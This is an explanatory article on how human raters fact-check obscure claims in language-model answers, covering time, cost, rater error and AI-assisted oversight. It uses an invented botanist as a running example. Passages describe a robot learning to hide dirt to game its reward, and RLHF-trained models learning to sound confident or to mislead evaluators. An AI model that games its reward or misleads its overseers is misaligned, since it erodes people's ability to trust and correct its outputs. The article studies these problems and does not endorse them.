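# Checking obscure factual claims: the limits of human raters and whether AI critique can cover more prompts

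## What do human raters check, and what does it mean to cover a prompt?

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what the models write. These raters may be crowdworkers recruited online, trained fact-checkers or subject specialists. Developers use their judgments to train and test the models. Much of the work concerns helpfulness or tone, but raters also decide whether answers are true, which is hard when the subject is a minor historical figure or a technical field. Raters then have time to check answers to only a small share of the questions people ask a model. Several research groups have proposed using AI systems to point out likely errors to raters or to look up the facts without them. It is still an open question how many more answers could be checked this way and whether the resulting judgments would be good enough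 to train on.

### How a rating becomes training

A prompt is a request to a model, and the response is everything the model writes back. For example, a prompt might be "Write a short biography of the botanist Winifred Garrow". Garrow is an invented schoolteacher who studied the plants of Northumberland, in northern England, around 1900, and in this example almost nobody has written about her.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on human judgments. The usual method goes back to OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built with the help of 40 contractors and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The team first trained an existing model, GPT-3, on demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The model then produced several responses to each of about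 33,000 prompts, and the contractors ranked them. The team used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely.

The reward model usually rests on a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(x, A)$ is the score for response $A$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $A$ to $B$ is

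$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

and training adjusts $r$ until these probabilities fit the choices that the raters made. Only the difference between two scores matters, and truth appears nowhere in the formula. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, points out that the response a rater chooses is often not correct in any absolute sense. It only has to beat the alternative. If two biographies of Garrow both give the wrong year of birth, the rater still picks one, and the pair contains no information about the year. It is worse if only one biography has the year wrong and the rater, not noticing, prefers it because it reads better. Then the comparison counts in favour of the error.

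A reward model also scores any response to any prompt, including the many prompts no rater saw. This extrapolation works well for tone and helpfulness but is much less useful for facts, because a reward model of this basic kind looks nothing up and can only apply what it absorbed from its training text and from the errors raters happened to catch. In mathematics and programming, a program can often test the answer, and developers then use the result directly as the reward, but no such program exists for facts like Garrow's year of birth.

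AI models now provide much of the feedback that once came only from human comparisons. Lambert puts the price of one human preference in 2026 at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the price of an AI model's judgment at less than a cent. AI feedback has not completely replaced human data, however. Some of the research Lambert cites gets the best results by sending the difficult items to people and the rest to a model.

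Raters make the same kind of judgment in testing. Ouyang and colleagues had their contractors rate responses to prompts from customers whose data was not used in training, and the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. The team also measured how often the models made things up, and reported 21% for InstructGPT against 41% for GPT-3. That measurement covered tasks such as summarising, where the response should contain only information from a text the user supplied. A rater can check these responses by reading the text, but the Garrow biography question comes with no text, so the rater has to find the evidence. Errors that raters miss in testing make the model look more truthful than it is, while errors they miss in training can change what it later writes.

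### Claims, factual errors and obscurity

A claim is one statement within a response that can be true or false on its own. A short biography can easily contain a dozen, so a single verdict on the whole response doesn't show which claims are wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study of fact-checking at Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked raters about one sentence at a time, because reliable reference labels (the verdicts treated as correct when scoring raters) are easier to collect for sentences than for whole responses. Raters could call a sentence accurate, inaccurate, unsupported or disputed, mark it as needing no source, or say they couldn't assess it with confidence. When scoring the raters, the researchers treated every verdict other than "accurate" as "inaccurate", and counted a failure to assess as a mistake.

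Counting "unsupported" claims as "inaccurate" is reasonable for most subjects but works less well for someone like Garrow. If a true statement about her is recorded only in a parish register, a rater with a search engine can't tell it from one the model made up.

A factual error by a language model is usually called a hallucination, which OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as a plausible but false statement that the model generates. The research paper behind that post, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), reports that three popular models answered a question about the title of co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the right title or year. A reader who did not already know the correct title and year could not have told from the answers that they were wrong.

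A model can also decline to answer, which should be counted separately. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. A later model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. A score that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher.

The Garrow biography will serve as a running example. Suppose the response makes twelve claims. Four are easy to check, five depend on very few sources, and three need a botanist. Seven of them are these:

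| Claim in the biography | What a rater needs to settle it |
|---|---|
| Hexham, where Garrow lived, is in Northumberland | A map |
| The Linnean Society of London elected its first women fellows in 1904 | A web search |
| Garrow was born in 1871 | A birth register or census return, and a way to rule out namesakes |
| She taught at a girls' school in Hexham until 1911 | School records or local newspapers, possibly only on paper |
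| She published a list of the county's mosses in 1908 | The journal of a local naturalists' society, which a few libraries hold |
| A hawkweed that she named as new is the same species as one named earlier | The technical literature on hawkweeds, and the training to follow it |
| She told two similar hawkweeds apart by the hairs on their flower stalks | Her paper, the specimens and a specialist's eye |

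Suppose also that two of the twelve claims are false. The moss list actually came out in 1911, and botanists still treat her hawkweed as a separate species. Both errors sound as plausible as the true claims.

An obscure claim is one with few accessible sources or one that takes specialist knowledge to judge. Anyone with the journal and enough time could confirm the date of the moss list, but more time would not help a layperson with the hawkweed, because the difficulty is in understanding the evidence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses medical advice to illustrate this second kind. A language model has memorised a great deal of medical research, along with a great deal that is out of date or debunked. A rater with no clinical training may find dozens of pages on a treatment and still not know which to believe. A few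 claims, such as the one in the last row of the table, are obscure in both ways, and some questions have no answer that anyone could now establish.

### Coverage

Coverage is the range of prompts whose responses get a factual check accurate enough to use. It is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the checks already made, so a little notation helps. Let $D$ be the mix of prompts that people send to a model. For each prompt $x$, let $q(x)$ be the probability that the check on its response reaches the right verdict, with $q(x) = 0$ if nobody and nothing checks it. Let $\tau$ be the lowest accuracy that a developer can use. Then

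$$\text{coverage} = P_{x \sim D}\big(q(x) \ge \tau\big)$$

whereas accuracy on the checked prompts is the average of $q(x)$ over those prompts alone.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, and raters check the responses to 500 of them and reach the right verdict 90% of the time. Raising that to 97% with better instructions is a real gain, but coverage is still at most 5%. We also can't infer much from the 97% about the other 9,500 prompts, because the 500 are unlikely to be a fair sample. If the developer drops the items on which raters gave up or ran out of time, the remaining prompts will lean towards subjects with a good encyclopaedia article and won't include Garrow.

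How high $\tau$ should be depends on how the verdicts are used. A test that reports an average over thousands of responses can be useful despite random mistakes by the raters, especially if the developer knows roughly how common they are. Mistakes that follow a pattern are more harmful in training, since the model can learn to produce whatever the raters regularly miss. The right $\tau$ also depends on whether the verdict concerns a claim or a whole response. If a check is right on 95% of claims and its mistakes are independent, it gets all twelve claims about Garrow right only about 54% of the time ($0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$). At 99% per claim, the figure is about 89%.

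### Two meanings of "scalable oversight"

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for this problem and also for a different one. The term comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which uses it for cases where a full evaluation takes too long to repeat for every training example. The designers of a cleaning robot, for example, would like to reward it according to how pleased the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Since nobody can do that for every example, they use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may learn to hide the dirt. The paper treats this as a learning problem in which the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts but has to do well on all of them. As a first experiment, it suggests showing the reward on a random 10% of attempts.

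For fact-checking, "random" in that proposal is optimistic, because the responses that go unchecked are disproportionately the obscure ones, where a model is also likely to be wrong.

Bowman and colleagues gave the term its other meaning, which is supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In that situation, the human might not recognise a good answer even with unlimited time. Both meanings are still used. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines scalable oversight in terms of limited resources and bandwidth. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists the high cost of frequent human evaluation among its origins, but also includes systems beyond human expertise in its goal.

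Google DeepMind's researchers now prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system more capable than its supervisors. Jain and colleagues explain in a footnote that the older term can also mean spreading oversight across a large number of inputs. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define the goal of amplified oversight as a standard for human feedback. A person's feedback on a superhuman system's output should be as good as if that person understood all of the system's reasons for it and could reflect without limit. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), however, treat the two terms as synonyms in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*.

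Obscure claims are hard to check mainly because there are so many of them. For each claim in the Garrow biography, there is someone who could check it, such as a librarian or a hawkweed specialist, but these people don't have enough hours to check millions of such responses. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make a similar point about AI-written code in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They expect the quantity of code to overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand.

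The two problems share proposed solutions. Shah and colleagues explain amplified oversight with the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers could check it, but only very slowly, so a second AI system points to a few suspect lines and a person judges those. The obstacle in this example is the lawyers' time, although Shah and colleagues' larger concern is superhuman systems.

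The second system writes a critique, which is text that points out possible errors in a response, with or without evidence. A useful critique of the Garrow biography might point out that the naturalists' journal published its first issue in 1910, so it cannot have published a moss list in 1908. The rater still has to decide whether the objection is correct. An automated checker is an AI system that searches for evidence on each claim and gives its own verdict. Developers can show its findings to a rater or use its verdict without one. Without a rater, coverage depends only on how often the checker is right, not on how many hours people can work.

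## How long does it take a person to check an obscure answer?

Estimates of how long a person needs to check one claim range from about ten seconds to several hours. Most come from researchers who recorded the human effort while building test sets for automated checkers. Much of the spread arises because the teams worked under very different conditions.

### What the rater does

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) describes how professional fact-checkers usually work. They pick out the statements to check, turn them into questions, collect evidence and reach a verdict.

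A rater checking the Garrow biography would start by splitting it into claims. "She published a list of the county's mosses in 1908" has to become "Winifred Garrow published a list of the mosses of Northumberland in 1908", so that the claim names the person and the county to look up. Language models can now do most of this work. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026), a small model split 170 Japanese answers into 1,952 claims, and raters found only 20 of them unreadable.

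The rater then has to make sure that each source is about the right person. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelance fact-checkers to check biographies written by models, and traced some of the checkers' disagreements to a mix-up of Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. Winifred Garrow could be harder to identify. If a census lists three women with that name, the rater needs an address or an occupation to tell which one became the schoolteacher, and a wrong guess invalidates every check that relies on that record.

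Searching and reading probably take the most time. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), ten academics checked answers by ChatGPT, and collecting evidence and judging whether it supported the claim took the most time and patience. In an early trial without special software, searching took skill, particularly for obscure facts such as the most popular brand of bottled water in Israel. For genetics and astronomy, the raters needed some knowledge of the subject even to search properly. Wang and colleagues don't say how many minutes each step took, and nobody else seems to have measured it.

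Nakov and colleagues point out that the evidence may also be in a long document, a recording or a language that the rater can't read. Sometimes the rater reads all of it and finds nothing. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their fact-checkers had marked as unsupported. In seven of them, the error became clear only after reading a whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it should have if the claim were true, such as a film role.

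False claims may be slow to check for the same reason. In the main part of Wang and colleagues' study, software supplied five passages of evidence for each of 661 claims, and raters searched by hand when these weren't enough. They had to search for 76 of the 159 false claims, almost half, but for only about a quarter of the true ones. A false claim that Garrow published a moss list in 1908 would be similar, since nobody is likely to have written a page stating that she didn't.

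Finally, the rater judges the sources and decides, which can require more searching. When sources conflicted, Wang and colleagues' raters considered which was more reliable and went back to look for more evidence.

### Measured rates

Niwa and colleagues give the fullest account of the time and money that checking takes. They built a benchmark, JSFactCheckBench, from models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media, such as whether it costs money to call an ambulance in Japan. Three raters from a professional annotation company each judged all 1,952 claims, for a total of 5,856 annotations. This took 294 hours, or about three minutes per annotation and nine minutes per claim. The contract cost 2.3 million yen (about $14,600), or about $7.50 per claim.

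Some raters work far faster. Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) report in *MUCH* that people got through roughly 350 claims an hour, or one every ten seconds. The team still considered 100 hours of this too expensive and had AI models label the full data set. Min and colleagues paid $4 per biography to freelancers who earned $15 to $25 an hour. If all of that money went on checking, each biography took 10 to 16 minutes. The biographies contained 26 to 41 facts on average, depending on which model wrote them, so each fact took between 14 and 37 seconds.

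At the slower end, Wang and colleagues estimate that checking an answer of 120 words took about an hour and a half without their software, and an answer of 400 words more than four hours. With the software, an answer of 50 to 150 words took 15 to 30 minutes. Their data set has about one claim for every ten words, so both estimates without the software come to between six and eight minutes per claim, only two or three times Niwa and colleagues' three minutes.

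The slowest work was on specialised research. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied long reports that AI research agents had written on scientific questions. In a pilot, checking one difficult claim could take hours because the evidence was scattered over several technical sources, and a single report could contain hundreds of claims. They gave up on checking whole reports and sampled 40 claims from each. The project still took PhD students more than 400 hours, at an average of about $30 an hour.

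| Study | Text | Evidence supplied | Raters per claim | Time per claim for one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dentan and colleagues | Fragments of very short answers | A Wikipedia page containing the answer | Two, on a sample | About 10 seconds |
| Min and colleagues | Biographies | English Wikipedia | One for 90% of the work | 14 to 37 seconds (estimated from pay) |
| Niwa and colleagues | Answers about online rumours | Up to ten web pages | Three | 3 minutes |
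| Wang and colleagues, without software | Answers chosen for likely errors | None | Two, who then compared notes | 6 to 8 minutes (estimated from length) |
| Huang and colleagues | Research reports | None at first | One expert | Hours, for a hard claim |

### Why the figures differ

The fast raters mostly didn't have to search. Every question in Dentan and colleagues' set came with a link to a Wikipedia page containing the answer. Min and colleagues chose only people with a Wikipedia article and had the raters check against Wikipedia alone. They also gave each rater three biographies of the same person at once to save time.

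Niwa and colleagues gave their raters up to ten web pages for each claim, already collected with a search engine. They left out PDFs because reading documents of dozens of pages would have made the work too expensive. This was reasonable for a benchmark, but the naturalists' journal with Garrow's moss list, if it is online at all, is probably a scanned PDF.

The teams also differed on when a check was finished. Dentan and colleagues' raters could only answer "correct" or "incorrect", because the team had dropped a third, neutral option. In Min and colleagues' study, a rater who found nothing in Wikipedia marked the claim as unsupported and moved on. Niwa and colleagues let raters stop at the first page that settled a claim, or record "not enough information" if none did. "Not enough information" was the final label for 29% of the claims.

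Huang and colleagues set a much higher standard, counting a sentence in a research report as supported only if the sources covered every part of it and no equally credible source contradicted any part. A rater can always look at one more paper, so there is no obvious stopping point. Wang and colleagues' raters also corrected the false claims and rewrote the answers, so they spent some of their hour and a half editing.

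Adding raters multiplies the cost, but for obscure claims an extra rater may contribute more than another vote. If one of Niwa and colleagues' three raters found a page that settled a claim and the other two found nothing, the team kept the verdict backed by evidence, so using three raters was a little like making three separate attempts to find the answer. Adding experts seems to help less. Huang and colleagues found that a second expert from a slightly different field often just deferred to the first.

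Speed also depends on how well the rater knows the subject, and raters can struggle even with one close to their own. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, people who specialised in one branch of language-model research were slower and less accurate on reports about another branch. Even someone who had worked on the report's topic but since moved to another could find checking much harder, because they no longer knew the latest papers.

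### Well-known and little-known subjects

There is hardly any direct evidence on how much longer it takes to check claims about a little-known subject. Min and colleagues came close to testing this. They picked 183 people from five levels of fame, measured by how often Wikipedia mentions them and how many people view their pages. They report that ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known, but they don't appear to have compared how long the fact-checkers took. Unlike Garrow, even the most obscure of these people had a Wikipedia page.

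The closest comparison is in Wang and colleagues' study, where the software's evidence settled 439 of the 661 claims and the raters had to search by hand for evidence on the other 222. Of those 222, 125 were true, and Wang and colleagues describe these as specialist knowledge or facts that few people know outside a particular country, region or company. Another 21 remained unsettled after the manual search.

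Obscure claims seem to take more work to check, but we can't tell from this how many more minutes they take. The one-third share isn't a good estimate for ordinary prompts either, because the team chose answers that were likely to contain errors. The software was a 2023 system that often returned irrelevant passages, and a better search tool might have left less for the raters to do. A developer could get a more useful number fairly easily by repeating Min and colleagues' study with a timer.

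### Pricing the Garrow biography

The biography has twelve claims, close to the average of 11.3 in Niwa and colleagues' answers. At their rates, checking it would take

12 claims × 3 minutes × 3 raters = 108 minutes

and cost 12 × $7.50 = $90. That is far more than Lambert's price for an ordinary human preference.

The developer would probably get little for most of that $90. The raters would likely settle the four easy claims but record "not enough information" for most of the other eight, including the two false ones.

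 The bill would be the same, and the response still wouldn't count towards coverage.

Finding the answers would take longer. Suppose a rater spends three minutes on each of the four easy claims and an hour on each of the five with few sources, and a botanist spends an hour on each of the remaining three. The total is a little over eight hours, with only one opinion on each claim. The hours are guesses, though fairly modest ones compared with Huang and colleagues' pilot. They exclude trips to an archive and time spent waiting for a library to copy an article.

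The cost of those hours depends on who does the work. Mercor recruits people to train and grade AI models. Its advertisement *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to people with strong online research skills. That is well above the US average of $31 for AI trainers in early 2026, according to Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary*. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Mercor claimed an average of $86 an hour across all its experts.

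Some specialists cost far more. *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Bloomberg, lists $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers. Rates also vary widely within a field. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* listed a median of $180 an hour for medicine and nursing roles at one recruiter, Handshake AI, and $37 at another, Invisible. These are all advertised rates, many of them for writing questions or grading answers rather than checking facts, and none shows what a hawkweed specialist would charge.

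The eight hours would cost about $540, with a generalist paid $55 an hour and a botanist paid $86. Getting three opinions on every claim would bring the total to about $1,600.

Suppose the 40 InstructGPT contractors had fact-checked two responses to each of their roughly 33,000 prompts, with every response as long as the Garrow biography. Even at the cheaper rate of $90 and 108 minutes per response, the work would have taken about 119,000 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work for each contractor, and cost about $5.9 million. A large developer could afford that, and many real responses are shorter or contain fewer facts. At $540 per response, the cost would be about $36 million, and the developer would also have to find the specialists.

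Raters would also have to repeat much of this work. Professional fact-checkers can reuse a verdict when a politician repeats a claim, and Nakov and colleagues mention one false claim that Donald Trump repeated more than 80 times. But a language model asked twice about Garrow may give two different years of birth, and the rater then has to check both.

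## Why do raters get obscure and specialised claims wrong, and what does that do to training?

More time would prevent only some of raters' mistakes. A rater could spend an hour on the Garrow biography and still mark a true claim as false because nobody has put the evidence online, or accept a false one because the record they found is about a different Winifred Garrow.

### When no source settles the claim

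A search can turn up sources that confirm a claim, sources that contradict it, or neither. Huang and colleagues had their raters label each sentence "supported", "contradictory" if a reliable source refuted any part, or "inconclusive" if some part had neither support nor a credible refutation. But when they scored automated checkers, they merged "contradictory" and "inconclusive" into "unsupported", much as Jain and colleagues did with their own labels.

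How much harm this does depends on how many of the true claims a search can confirm. Suppose that a share $p$ of claims are true, and that a search finds support for a share $s$ of the true ones and for none of the false ones. The probability that a claim is true even though the search found nothing is

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

Six of the eight obscure claims about Garrow are true, so $p = 0.75$. If she were famous and a search could confirm 95% of the true claims, an unconfirmed claim would have only a 13% chance of being true. If a search can confirm only a third of the true claims, that chance is 67%. A rater who then marks all six unconfirmed claims as false will be wrong about four of them.

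Evidence can also go out of date. SciFact, a test set that pairs scientific claims with abstracts of research papers, includes the claim that ADHD medication does not raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. SciFact labels the claim true, and earlier work, including a 2011 study, found no increase. But Huang and colleagues point to a 2024 study with a longer follow-up that reported a modest rise in cardiovascular disease. A rater who read only the 2011 study would have felt sure of the answer, but might reasonably have chosen "inconclusive" after reading both.

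### Shared names

Wikipedia has articles on two men called Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and a man known for American football who died in 1970. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked an open model, Llama-2-13b-chat, for a biography of Dick Hanley, and it combined the two into one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports each date, so a rater who checked them separately would accept both. Min and colleagues' scoring method, which counts the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, gives this biography 100%.

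Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They changed the scoring rule so that all claims that seem to describe one person must match a single person's Wikipedia page. The new rule lowered two open models' scores by 8% to 16%. ChatGPT mixed people up much less, and newer models may do better still.

Splitting a response into claims makes checking manageable, but it can hide this kind of error, especially if different raters check different claims. The Hanley mix-up is easy to discover because Wikipedia lists both men. No similar list exists for people named Winifred Garrow, so a rater who finds a birth record for one may never learn that there was another.

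Companies share names too. The raters in Wang and colleagues' study accepted the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. That date is right for the Japanese company, but Huang and colleagues note that the brand began as an American dairy store in 1939.

### Sources that a layperson misreads

Another SciFact claim, labelled as supported by the evidence, is that a gene called CHEK2 "is not associated with breast cancer". The abstract describes a study that compared 1,577 women with breast cancer to 1,513 without and found no convincing link between common versions of the gene and the disease. The study also found a rare mutation in 0.7% of the patients and 0.4% of the other women. This difference would mean the mutation roughly doubles the odds of cancer, but with so few carriers it could be due to chance. Geneticists already regard such mutations as a moderate risk, so Huang and colleagues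 changed the label to false.

A rater without training in genetics could easily read "no convincing association" and stop there, and whoever wrote the original label may have done something similar. Huang and colleagues compared 188 of SciFact's labels with their own automated checker's verdicts and examined the 29 disagreements. In 12 of them, the abstract did not back up the label.

The claim about Garrow's hawkweed could mislead a rater in the same way. An old plant list might treat her species and the earlier one as the same, so a layperson who found it would have a respectable source for a false claim. A botanist would know to look for a more recent treatment of the group.

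### Confident wording

Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. The summary stated that poetry improves memory by 27%, but the study did not cover memory. Illingworth, who wrote the paper, caught the error but admits that nothing in the summary would have revealed it if the paper had been someone else's.

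Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much tone affects raters. They gave several models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or unsure, and crowdworkers then marked the errors in the responses. For comparison, the researchers annotated a sample themselves, though they acknowledge that their annotations were not strictly unbiased. The crowdworkers reported too few factual errors overall, especially in assertive responses. When a response sounded unsure, they reported more factual errors than usual, although the researchers found fewer. Long words and technical terms made no significant difference to the crowdworkers' count.

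Raters' general impression of a response can also affect how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a response that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the response useless but no less true, and the instructions said to judge truth in absolute terms. The crowdworkers still marked these responses as less factual.

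Two studies from 2026 found similar effects in people using chatbots. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was badly wrong. A verification tool made them more sceptical. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some participants always checked the answers and others never did. Paid raters have more reason to check than ordinary users, so the effect on rating may be smaller.

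### Experts working alone

Subject experts should avoid at least some of these mistakes. To find out how well they do without AI help, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had published as first authors and reviewed papers in their area. The students worked in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. The team chose students over professors because professors in a pilot had often paid less attention to fine detail.

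The conditions favoured the experts. Each expert wrote six research questions about subjects they had published on, and three AI research agents answered them with long reports. The expert then picked the one report from each agent that they felt most confident about checking.

The team hid some claims with known answers among those the experts had to check. It planned for these to make up 25% of all items, with four unsupported claims for every supported one. The supported claims were narrow statements that matched the source they cited. The team made the unsupported ones by altering sentences from the reports to imitate errors it had seen AI agents make. One alteration swapped the findings of two studies of antibiotic resistance in soil. Another changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. A third called persistence the primary factor in language learners' listening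 scores, when the study had found it was one of several. The experts knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

The experts got 60.8% of the hidden claims right, despite reporting high confidence in their answers. A faulty answer key is unlikely to explain the score. When the team later showed them the hidden claims and how each was made, the experts agreed with the intended verdict in 99.3% of cases.

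The figure depends heavily on the mix of claims. The final test set contains 143 hidden claims, and 120 of them are inserted errors, so an expert who called everything unsupported would have scored 84%. The experts' score of 60.8% means they got 87 claims right. They therefore caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 errors (53% to 73%), depending on how many of the 23 supported claims they recognised.

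Errors were much less common among the test set's ordinary claims, 27% of which were unsupported. Experts who recognised every true claim but caught only 53% of the errors would still be right about 87% of the time on that mix. Because accuracy depends on the share of errors, we can't compare the 60.8% directly with the 75.1% that Google DeepMind's crowd raters scored on a different set of sentences.

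It is also unclear whether inserted errors are easier or harder to notice than natural ones. A changed number leaves a sentence that otherwise looks normal, whereas an agent's own mistake may come with other signs of confusion. But an agent that has misunderstood a paper may repeat the misunderstanding throughout the report, which would make it look more credible. The sample was also small, with 15 reports at three per expert, which suggests that only five experts took part. The experts did much better later, when they reviewed an AI checker's evidence.

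### When more raters help

The usual remedy for rater error is to ask several people and take the majority verdict. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 0.78$$

or 78% of the time. This works well for lapses of attention, which are common in long sessions. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, raters concentrated on the first several claims and then did worse as they worked through the report.

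Extra raters don't help when they share a reason for being wrong. If a misleading abstract leaves each rater with a 40% chance of judging a claim correctly, a majority vote of three raters will be right only 35% of the time.

Raters agree less about factual errors than about most other faults. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers scored 0.94 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. But agreement can rise without the verdict becoming more accurate, as when a second expert simply defers to the first, which Huang and colleagues often saw.

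For the most specialised claims, there may be no suitable rater to add. Three generalists who can't follow the literature on hawkweeds are not much better than one. A developer who has found one hawkweed specialist also has little reason to look for a second, because the money would usually be better spent on a first opinion about something else.

### Contract raters at Google

Until December 2024, contractors who rated Google's Gemini models could skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to rate it, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relied on TechCrunch's account of internal guidance, reports that new instructions then told them, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They were to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They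 could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful material that required special consent forms. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the task to someone better qualified.

Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would score only what they understood.

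The reply makes sense for formatting, which a layperson can judge in a medical answer, but it is less reassuring about facts. Even if Google uses the ratings only for measurement, inaccurate ratings of medical answers make it harder to tell whether a new version of the model gives better answers.

Varsha Bansal's September 2025 Guardian article describes working conditions at GlobalLogic, the contractor that employs many of these raters. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces it in full. Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers, one of whom said her time limit had fallen from 30 minutes to 15 for a task that meant reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words, and sometimes more. At the pace of Wang and colleagues' raters without software, a rater can properly check about two claims in 15 minutes and has to judge the rest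 by how they sound.

The workers also described tasks outside their expertise. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer with less than a week of training, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Another rater had to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics, though he had "no knowledge" of either. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach a consensus, but one worker said the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing their answers. Pay started at $16 an hour, or $21 for the more qualified "super raters", well below the $50 to $60 that Mercor advertised for skilled online researchers.

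These accounts come from ten people at one contractor and don't show how often the ratings were wrong. Google again said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models.

### Gaps and guesses in the training data

If raters skip the prompts they can't judge, they leave a gap in the training data, and the reward model has to extrapolate from better-known subjects. If confident sentences with precise dates were usually correct on those subjects, the reward model may well score an invented date for Garrow just as highly.

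Making raters answer every prompt fills this gap with guesses. Suppose careful raters would prefer response $A$ to response $B$ with probability $P$, but a share $\varepsilon$ of all comparisons come out the wrong way round at random. The share of recorded comparisons that favour $A$ is then

$$P' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)P$$

which is closer to one half than $P$ is. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the better response still wins on average, but the developer needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons to detect the difference. An error rate of 10% requires about 1.6 times as many, 25% requires four times as many, and 40% requires 25 times as many.

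This takes a lot of work for a common kind of prompt, and it is hopeless for Garrow's year of birth because hardly anyone will compare two biographies of her. At best, the model can learn a general habit from many similar cases, such as expressing doubt about people it knows little about.

Some rating errors bias the model in a particular direction. If raters mark every unconfirmed claim as false, training will discourage true statements about obscure subjects along with false ones. The model might learn to leave out the details of Garrow's career or to decline the request. A developer worried about hallucinations might accept that loss. If raters let unconfirmed claims pass, training would instead encourage the model to invent details, since it could make the biography look more complete without penalty.

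### Training on convincing errors

Confident wording can earn a higher reward even when raters notice some of the errors. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers give each response an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive responses also tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Llama 2, which had been trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. The models differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness.

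Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this more directly by comparing the same models before and after RLHF. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators experienced in this kind of reading had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In a programming task, students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it.

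The researchers trained the reading model with two different rewards. One imitated human verdicts on similar arguments, and the other the general preferences of users on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare responses from two models. The programming reward depended only on whether the program passed the two easiest tests, which was close to how the students judged programs in a pilot.

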